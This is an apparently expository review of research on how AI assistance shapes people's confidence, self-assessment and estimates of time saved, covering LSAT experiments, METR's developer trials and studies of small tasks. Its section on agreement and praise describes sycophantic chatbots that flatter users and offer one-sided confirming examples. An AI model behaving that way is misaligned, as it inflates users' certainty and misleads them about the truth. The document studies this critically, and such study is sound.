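Many of the jobs people give to chatbots, unlike puzzles and income predictions, have no single right answer. Colombatto and colleagues asked people to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before and after planning each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it and in the AI's information. Everyone who got advice on an event saw the same text, which GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from it.

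In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to ask for the advice. They asked for it on 81% of the events, and 53% of the resulting plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's text. The plans written with advice covered about 55% of the steps in a model plan, twice as many as those written without it. But only 15% of them included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans written without advice.

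People who ask for advice may differ from people who don't, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on the second and third events or to work alone. This time the advice left out three steps. The plans written with advice were again more complete overall (55.5% of the steps against 43.5%), but again less likely to contain the steps the advice left out (18% against 25%).

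Colombatto and colleagues conclude that participants did not check the advice properly. That is probably part of the reason, but an omission is also harder to catch than a false statement. A person can read every line of a plan and find nothing wrong, but to notice what is missing she has to think of it herself, and she has little reason to try when the list is long and orderly.

Receiving this incomplete advice raised confidence in the AI, even when people had not chosen to receive it. The effect on self-confidence is much less clear. Average self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice raised it. Starting self-confidence predicted final self-confidence less strongly among people who got advice (p = 0.042). In their statistical model, this means that advice slightly raised self-confidence among people who started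 out unsure and slightly lowered it among people who started out sure.

Two other results also suggest a limited effect. When everyone planned the fourth event alone, those who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves than the rest. In the first study, self-confidence grew more among people who declined advice. The difference from Shaw and Nave's result may come from the questions. Their participants rated their answers, which a chatbot can improve, while participants here rated how confident they had been in planning the event, which is closer to judging themselves.

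### Agreement and praise

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and flatter them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy would mislead even a perfectly rational user who took the replies as independent evidence.

Batista and Griffiths base their argument on Bayes' rule for revising a belief when new data arrive. The user multiplies her belief in each hypothesis *h* by p(*d* | *h*), the probability of seeing the data *d* if *h* were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This leads towards the truth if the data come from the world. But if she tells a chatbot her guess, *h\**, and it looks for examples that fit, the examples come from p(*d* | *h\**) and support her guess whether or not it is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that across many such users, the average belief in each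 hypothesis stays the same, so the group as a whole learns nothing, even though each user grows more certain of her initial guess.

The effect can be strong. In a hypothetical game that uses the even numbers from 2 to 20, the secret rule is "any three even numbers". A player who has seen 2-4-6 suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two". Only 8 sequences fit her rule, while 1,000 fit the real one. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12, she reasons that this sequence had a 1 in 8 chance of coming up under her rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broader one, so the odds in favour of her rule rise 125-fold. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 would have refuted her rule.

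Batista and Griffiths ran a similar game with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The table gives the results for four of the five versions of the chatbot.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
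|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the ordinary chatbot, people became slightly more confident although almost none of them had found the rule. The fifth version praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. This suggests that the one-sided examples did more harm than the flattery. However, the game is artificial, and 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess.

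Conversations with AI can also raise or lower people's confidence in their opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye et al., 2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their views, while a disagreeable one made them less certain. One-sided facts caused the increase in certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right.

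Rathje and colleagues also found that after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, participants were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This rise was unwarranted, because a short conversation about a political issue is no evidence of intelligence. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that repeated praise could build up into lasting overconfidence. This hypothesis is plausible, but the chatbot experiment covered only brief conversations.

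Users might not welcome a more critical chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the ordinary one, but no more likely to change it. They also found it less trustworthy, even though it was right more often in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer (81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version).

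Policy opinions have no answer key, so Naveed and Fain could not tell whether the people who lost confidence had been too confident before.

### When higher confidence is warranted

A right answer from an AI makes the user more likely to be right, so she should be more confident. How much more depends on the chance that the AI is right about this kind of question (*a*), the chance that she keeps a right answer (*k*), and the chance that she replaces a wrong answer with a right one (*r*). The chance that her final answer is right is then

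*a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose a user working alone gets 50% of a set of questions right, and an AI gets 95% right. If she uses the AI, keeps 98% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, she will get 94% right. If her confidence in her answers also rose from 50% to 94%, it would match her accuracy.

By the same reasoning, Shaw and Nave's results depend heavily on the chatbot's error rate. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the chatbot raises the average score if it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. If people's confidence stayed at 77%, they would be less overconfident than people without the chatbot once it was right about two-thirds of the time. With a chatbot that was always right, they would overestimate themselves by about 6 points, compared with about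 20 for people working alone. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might well become more confident with a better chatbot.

A more accurate AI reduces bias in this way, but it doesn't help people find the remaining errors. A user who is 95% sure of every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time has no bias but, like Ruth, can't tell which answers to recheck.

Confidence in an answer also differs from confidence in oneself. A tenant who gets the right figure from a chatbot has good reason to believe it, but no new reason to think he could work out the next one himself. The drift Li and colleagues found was unwarranted because participants became surer of their own judgements while their accuracy stayed the same.

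People can also have too little confidence in an AI's answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so doubting the model's answer did not help them find a better one.

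More help does not always make people more confident, either. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions unaided or with AI support for memory, judgement, or both. Those who handed over only judgement became overconfident, those who handed over both became underconfident, and those working unaided were best calibrated. Perhaps those who handed over both did too little of the work to tell how well it had gone.

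## How people judge the score they reached with AI

After finishing a batch of work with an AI, a user often has to judge the result as a whole. Suppose the charity employee has answered 20 questions from tenants with a chatbot's help. She may send all the answers if she thinks only one is wrong, but she will probably go through them again if she thinks seven are.

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, *Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026) reports the best-known tests of this judgement, two experiments in which people answered law-school admission questions with ChatGPT. According to the figures in the preprint, AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. This doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

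### Two experiments with ChatGPT

The questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Each one presented a short argument and five possible answers, and required logic but no legal knowledge. Participants saw each question beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o. They had to send at least one prompt per question, with no upper limit. Then they chose an answer and rated their confidence in it. After 20 questions, they estimated how many they had solved correctly "using the AI".

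In the first experiment, 246 people using AI got an average of 12.98 questions right but thought they had got 16.50 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. For a comparison without AI, Fernandes and colleagues used data from Jansen and colleagues, whose participants averaged 9.45 on the same questions. On average, then, people with AI scored higher than people without it (augmentation) but not higher than ChatGPT alone (no synergy).

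Of the 246 participants, 136 beat ChatGPT's average of 13.65, which Fernandes and colleagues interpret as a sign of synergy in individual cases. This is weak evidence, because 59 of the 136 scored exactly 14, and ChatGPT must also have scored 14 or more in some of its runs to reach that average.

Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the average AUC, which measures how well confidence separated the two, was 0.62 (0.5 is chance). For 36 people the AUC was no better than chance, although with only 20 questions some of them may have been unlucky.

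Most participants relied heavily on ChatGPT. When asked how they had used it, 145 described pasting in the questions and trusting the answers, and about three quarters of all prompts were near copies of the questions. According to Aalto University, most users rarely prompted more than once per question. But participants sent 11,944 prompts, or 2.4 per question, according to the preprint, so if the university's description is right, a minority must have sent many more.

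### What people without AI thought of their scores

For the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. They also promised everyone an extra 50 pence for an accurate estimate, in case participants in the first experiment had simply not tried. (In the end they paid it to everyone.)

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
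| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so the experiment doesn't show that AI increases overestimation. A small effect in either direction is still possible, because the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +0.7 points for the difference in overestimation.

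The table's average of 9.71 for the group without AI is doubtful. The preprint gives that figure, but it also gives averages of 9.50 for those in the group who had taken the LSAT before and 9.52 for those who had not. If both are right, the overall average must lie between them. If it was 9.52, the group without AI overestimated its score by 4.1 points, slightly more than the group with AI.

The confidence ratings for single questions are also evidence against the headline claim. With ChatGPT, average confidence was about 85 and accuracy was 67%, a gap of 18 points. Without it, confidence was about 75 and accuracy was 49%, a gap of about 26 points. The scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so the ratings are not exactly probabilities, but by this measure people working alone were more overconfident than those using ChatGPT.

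Counting errors favours the opposite conclusion, because people with ChatGPT underestimated their errors by a larger proportion. They made 6.7 errors on average and thought they had made 2.9, which is 43% of the true number. People without it made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4, which is 62%. Both groups underestimated by about four errors, which is a larger share of the smaller total. The difference in proportion still matters to someone deciding how much to recheck, because AI users expected fewer than half of the errors they had made.

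The equal AUCs may also make the AI group look slightly better than it was, because easier tasks tend to produce higher AUCs and the task was easier with ChatGPT.

### Why the first experiment looked different

Most of the apparent effect of AI on overestimation in the first experiment came from the choice of comparison group. Participants in that experiment overestimated their scores by 3.5 points, more than double the 1.4 points for Jansen and colleagues' participants. But the people without AI in the second experiment scored about the same as Jansen and colleagues' participants and gave estimates nearly three points higher.

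The two groups without AI differed in several ways. Jansen and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, several years before Fernandes and colleagues recruited through Prolific, another site for finding paid participants. Jansen and colleagues offered no bonus for accuracy and asked for one overall judgement, whereas participants in the later study had already rated their confidence 20 times, usually highly, before estimating their score.

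Any of these differences could have raised the estimates. The bonus alone probably did not, since AI users overestimated by similar amounts with it (3.8 points) and without it (3.5).

In other studies, people with and without AI have underestimated themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Every group predicted too low a score, by 0.9 questions without AI and 0.5 with ordinary AI access, and the groups did not differ significantly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with and without AI predicted that they would get about 37% or 38% of a test right, and they averaged 51%. People in both studies were predicting a test score rather than judging finished work done with AI, but the results suggest that the direction of the error depends heavily on the test and the people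 taking it.

### Were people rating the AI?

Participants in the first experiment also estimated that they would have solved 11.61 questions alone and that ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 alone. Their estimate of the joint score, 16.50, was four fifths of the way from their own estimated solo score to ChatGPT's. They overrated ChatGPT, which averaged 13.65, by about as much as they overrated the joint result.

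The average of 17.74 is not quite reliable, because some people must have entered numbers over 20. The standard deviation is 8.65, and answers between 0 and 20 with that average can't have one above about 6.3. Fernandes and colleagues also give the averages by score, and two of the groups have a plausible spread. People who scored 14 estimated 17.7 for ChatGPT alone and 17.4 for the joint effort. People who scored 16 estimated 18.0 and 17.7. In both groups, the joint estimate was only 0.3 points lower.

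This is what one would expect if people judged the joint score mainly by judging the AI. That method is sensible for someone who copies every answer, because her score will be the same as ChatGPT's. If she misjudges her score, she has misjudged ChatGPT rather than herself. People's estimates also barely changed during the test, which is consistent with this explanation. Before they saw any of the 20 questions, they expected to get 15.96 right with ChatGPT, and after answering them all, they estimated 16.50.

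However, similar averages don't show that the same individuals gave similar answers to both questions. Checking this would require correlating each person's estimate for ChatGPT with their estimate of the joint score, which the preprint doesn't do. The explanation also has to account for the people without AI, who overestimated by just as much. Perhaps people are optimistic about test results in general, and their high opinion of ChatGPT was an example of this.

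### How the result depends on the AI's error rate

If people's estimates reflect a general opinion of AI more than the answers in front of them, how much they overestimate their scores will depend on how often the AI is wrong. A follow-up with newer models offers a rough check. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT questions and access to either GPT-5 or gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that shows its full reasoning. They chose the questions so that both models got five right and five wrong.

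The main aim was to find out whether showing people an AI's reasoning helps them judge their results.

| What participants saw | Score out of 10 | Estimate | Overestimation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | +1.7 | 0.59 |
| Summary of the reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | +2.0 | 0.59 |
| Full reasoning, with the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | +2.4 | 0.56 |

Neither kind of reasoning made people's estimates of their scores more accurate. Those who saw the full reasoning gave estimates no higher than anyone else's, but they overestimated the most because they scored lower. They also used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer, so the length of the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

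All three groups beat the models' score of 5, which looks like synergy, but part of the gain may come from how the researchers picked the questions. A model that missed a question during selection may get it right when a participant asks it.

In the follow-up, participants used an AI that was right on 50% of the questions and thought they had got about 80% right. In the earlier experiments, ChatGPT was right on 68%, and participants estimated their own scores at 83% and 86%. The AI's accuracy was 18 points lower in the follow-up, but people's estimates were only about 4 points lower. This comparison is loose because the people and questions were different. The follow-up had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have judged their scores more accurately alone.

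Current models make very few mistakes on ordinary LSAT questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models, and GPT-5 got 99.1% of 633 logical reasoning questions right. Kimi K2 Thinking got every question right on an official 77-question test that came out after its training data ended. Someone who copied GPT-5's answers to 20 such logical reasoning questions would get 19.8 right on average.

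Suppose a user copies every answer and always estimates that she got 17 out of 20.

| AI's accuracy | Her average score | Her bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | +7.0 |
| 68% (GPT-4o in the experiments) | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| 85% | 17.0 | 0 |
| 99.1% (GPT-5 on ordinary questions) | 19.8 | −2.8 |

She knows equally little about her results in every row, but she looks wildly overconfident with the weakest AI, perfectly calibrated at 85%, and modest with GPT-5. She could make her estimate of 17 correct with GPT-5 by rejecting one in seven of its right answers, which would improve her calibration but lower her score.

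Real users will probably raise their estimates of their scores as they learn that models have improved. Whether they overestimate or underestimate will depend on whether their opinion of the AI rises faster than its accuracy on the work they give it. The follow-up can't show which will happen, because the researchers didn't tell participants which model they were using and deliberately included questions it got wrong. Users could still greatly overestimate their scores on harder work, where models make many mistakes.

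A nearly perfect AI also makes sensitivity hard to measure. At GPT-5's accuracy, about five in six people who copied 20 answers would have none wrong, so their AUC could not be calculated.

### What happened to the Dunning–Kruger effect

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. By the usual definition, it was still there, since low performers overestimated themselves the most. These are the results of the first experiment, grouped by score:

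| Score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | +4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | +3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | +2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | +1.7 |

The difference between the lowest and highest groups was statistically significant in the first and second experiments. In the second, the standardised difference was about half as large with ChatGPT (0.73) as without AI (1.42).

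What disappeared was a particular distortion in a statistical model. The model gives each person *i* a skill, θᵢ, and turns it into a chance of answering correctly, Φ(θᵢ). The function Φ converts any number into a probability, so that a skill of 0 gives 50% and a skill of 1 gives 84%. A person's actual score depends on this chance. Their estimated score depends on a distorted version of it:

Φ((θᵢ + *b*) / σ)

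Here *b* is a bias that everyone in the group shares, measured on the model's skill scale, not in points. A positive *b* raises everyone's estimate. The other parameter, σ, stands for noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. Dividing by a σ above 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%, which raises the estimates of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones. If σ is 1, the division changes nothing and only the shared bias remains.

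The model gave *b* = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for the people without AI in Jansen and colleagues' data, and *b* = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 for the ChatGPT users in the first experiment. Putting these values into the formula gives the following estimates.

| True score out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, the weak performer overestimates by 2.7 points and the strong one underestimates by 1.5. With ChatGPT, everyone overestimates, the weak performer by 3.4 points and the strong one by 2.0. The strong performer overestimates by less only because estimates can't go above 20. Fernandes and colleagues therefore conclude that weak performers using AI have no special difficulty judging themselves.

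The second experiment supports this less strongly. The model estimated σ at 1.13 with ChatGPT (95% interval 0.93 to 1.36) and 1.53 without AI (1.18 to 1.96). The intervals overlap, and the one for ChatGPT users is consistent with a mild Dunning–Kruger pattern.

A simpler explanation is that AI brought people's scores closer together. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of scores was 3.6 without AI and 2.4 with it. When most people follow the same chatbot, the test no longer separates strong reasoners from weak ones, and more of the remaining difference is due to luck. If everyone within each group had been equally good and every question equally hard, chance alone would have produced about three quarters of the variance in the ChatGPT group's scores and about two fifths of the variance in the scores of the group without AI.

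Fernandes and colleagues argue that their model reduces the problem of regression to the mean because it estimates each person's underlying skill, θ, instead of using the raw score. But the model can't recover differences in skill that the scores barely reflect. When people use AI, θ also describes how well they perform with ChatGPT, which is a different skill from reasoning without help. They acknowledge that AI may have made participants "equally skilled yet unaware" without removing the underlying effect.

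### AI literacy and the "reversed" effect

In both experiments, the highest scorers overestimated themselves the least, not the most, as they would if the Dunning–Kruger effect were reversed. But Aalto University's press release also reports a "reversal" of the effect, and Live Science's *The more that people use AI* says that AI "almost reverses it".

Participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. The press release was describing the finding that those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for self-rated ability to appraise AI critically, and only the second was statistically significant. They were 0.05 and 0.09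 for self-rated practical skill with AI, and neither was significant.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data can't show causation. People who rate themselves generously will tend to report both more knowledge of AI and a higher score, even if neither causes the other. It would have helped to know whether people who rate their AI knowledge highly also overestimate themselves when they work alone, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to the group without AI.

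Live Science's headline goes beyond the study's evidence, because the questionnaire measured what people thought they knew and could do, not how much they used AI. The practical scale came closest to measuring use, and it had no reliable link to overestimation.

In the second experiment, people who rated their technical understanding highly were somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21 with AUC). The link in the first experiment was in the same direction but weaker, and could have been chance.

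### The "decoupling" account

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, takes these experiments as evidence for a broader theory that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of the work, the person's understanding, their belief about their own ability, and the accuracy of that belief. Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling" and rejects the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect worse. For example, novices could once judge their ability partly from the quality of their essays, but they can learn much less about it from an essay written with AI.

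The theory claims that AI improves the quality of people's work much more than their understanding, and that their view of themselves rises with the quality of the work, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch expects the problem to be smaller for people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* (2026) offers a similar framework, in which people can also underestimate themselves.

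The experiments with ChatGPT are Koch's main direct evidence, and they support the theory only in part. Participants' estimates rose by almost exactly as much as their scores. But participants were estimating what they had solved "using the AI", so their estimates should have risen with their scores, and the rise doesn't show that they mistook ChatGPT's ability for their own. The experiments didn't measure understanding.

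Calibration didn't get worse in the second experiment either. Koch cites the overestimate of about four points but doesn't mention that people without AI overestimated by as much. The correlation between people's estimates and their scores was slightly higher with ChatGPT (0.34) than without it (0.25), even though scores varied less with ChatGPT, which should have lowered the correlation.

The theory could still be right despite this result, because it allows calibration to either stay the same or get worse. This makes it hard to refute by testing joint performance alone. Its more distinctive claim is that people take good joint work as evidence of their own understanding and ability. Testing that claim requires asking people about their own ability separately from the joint score.

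## How people judge the time and effort AI saves them

Suppose the charity employee finishes her email to the director in 11 minutes and tells a colleague that the chatbot saved her a quarter of an hour. She can time the 11 minutes, but the saving also depends on how long the email would have taken her alone. She has to guess that, and will probably never find out, because she didn't write it alone. She saved 14 minutes if she would have needed 25, but only 4 if she would have needed 15.

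She may also underestimate the time she did spend. Waiting for a draft can feel like a pause, and reading it can feel like a formality once it's written, so she may remember little more than the three minutes she spent on the prompt.

People notice a faster step more easily than a change in the total time a task takes. In the simulated clinic visits described in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, software that drafts a clinician's notes cut documentation from 36% of the visit to 11%, but the visits were not significantly shorter overall. A doctor who correctly remembers typing less may therefore wrongly believe that her day was shorter.

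People may also think a task took less time than it did because it felt easier, for example when the chatbot spares the employee the struggle over wording.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

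The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. So if a task would have taken an hour without AI, it took about 71 minutes with AI, while they believed it took 48. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

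The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The developers recorded their own hours but didn't notice the 19% difference, which would be very hard to see in one person's records. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks, which took anywhere from minutes to hours, and used AI on roughly half of them. No one did the same task both with and without AI. METR could detect the difference only by assigning tasks at random and pooling all the developers' results.

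Screen recordings show where some of the time went. When developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often, and one said he went on Twitter while he waited.

Becker and colleagues suggest that the misjudgement contributed to the slowdown, because developers who had noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several found the work less effortful with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But developers who knew they were working more slowly would not have reported being 20% faster.

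People can also underestimate the time AI saves them. In a 2022 experiment reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 56%. Yet the Copilot users estimated their productivity gain at 35%. The programmers without Copilot gave the same estimate after watching a one-minute video about it.

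Using the tool therefore made no difference to the average guess. In METR's trial, the developers' estimate of the time saved also barely changed, from 24% before to 20% after. Perhaps people base these estimates on their general opinion of AI, much as those who took the law-school test with ChatGPT gave similar estimates of their score before and after. Someone who always says "about a quarter faster" will overestimate the benefit of a tool that slows her down and underestimate the benefit of one that doubles her speed.

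### Why the 2026 update is hard to interpret

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including coding agents, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the 10 returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but a slowdown is still possible for either group.

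METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Pay for participants had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to accept working without AI.

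METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones with the highest expected savings. This assumes that savings are largest where people expect them to be, which is plausible, but METR's first trial is a reason for caution.

Agents also make time harder to count. Some developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken them. If a developer starts an agent, answers email for 50 minutes and then spends 10 minutes checking the code, the task took her either an hour or a little over 10 minutes, depending on whether she would have answered the email anyway.

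### What "three times as fast" means

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People can give different but accurate answers about how much AI speeds up their work, because the speedup depends on which tasks they count. In a note on definitions, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to write four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time she needs for code, so she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day.

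| Tasks counted | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day: 4 documents, 4 pieces of code | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| Her new day: 4 documents, 8 pieces of code | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in the value of her work is between the two figures. The first is too low because it ignores the benefit of shifting time to work that AI has made faster, and the second is too high because she would not have chosen to write eight pieces of code if each took as long as it did before AI.

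The speedup people report can be much larger than the gain in the value of their work. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on his usual work and the other 4 building a website with AI. The website would have taken him 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so he can truthfully say he worked 3.9 times as fast. But he would never have spent three weeks on the website, and it may matter little to his research. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it much quicker.

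METR also doubts that its survey answers were accurate, even those about value. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement, though they may also have overcorrected or do a different kind of work. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views about AI.

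Reports of hours saved raise the same problem, because it isn't clear what "hours saved" means for work that nobody would otherwise have done. For *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), technical employees of the software company JetBrains rated the coding agents they had used in the past week and reported a median saving of 10 hours. Those who had used an agent only for coding reported 3 hours, while those who had also used it for at least two other activities, such as research or planning, reported 10. In 58% of the ratings, respondents said they had taken on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

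Saving time with AI can also create work for other people. Of 299 JetBrains employees, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The question about hours saved did not cover this time, so a company that added up its employees' answers would overstate its gain.

### Jobs of a minute or two

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take no more than a few minutes. The tasks ranged from adding 27 and 56 to summarising a 200-word story. The AI was GPT-4o in a chat window.

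In one study, 600 people predicted how much time and effort each task would take, and 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with AI. Although 307 people did both, the researchers compared group averages rather than each person's prediction with their own result.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
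| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it.

People predicted well how long these small tasks would take them alone, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected. They spent about 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the reply, and they seem to have overlooked much of this time. They predicted the effort of working with AI accurately but overestimated the effort of working alone. Their optimism about time was largely specific to AI, since they expected help from another, highly intelligent participant to save only 11 seconds.

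In another of the studies, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot on each task. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would use it on 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own use. But the separate group was asked how they would *prefer* to do the task, which is not quite a forecast. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, even if someone was just curious or only wanted to check an answer. The chat window sat directly below the answer box, which may have tempted people who would not have gone looking for a chatbot.

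The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Some of its 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, and others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI also agreed less strongly that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although people who chose AI for those tasks took about 7 seconds longer than people who didn't.

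So a little experience made the misjudgement worse. However, people got no feedback, because the researchers recorded their times but did not use them to correct anyone's beliefs. The study also covered only one session, and some people may have kept using the method they had just used.

### Whether ease passes for speed

The companion paper *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people confuse saved effort with saved time. In an experiment with similar tasks, AI reduced effort by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale but did not reduce average time. Across tasks, time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26), so a person who judged one by the other would often be wrong.

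This makes the confusion possible but does not show that it happens. The people who predicted large savings had not yet done the tasks, so any feeling of ease must have come from their earlier use of AI. Yet people who used AI more often did not make larger errors.

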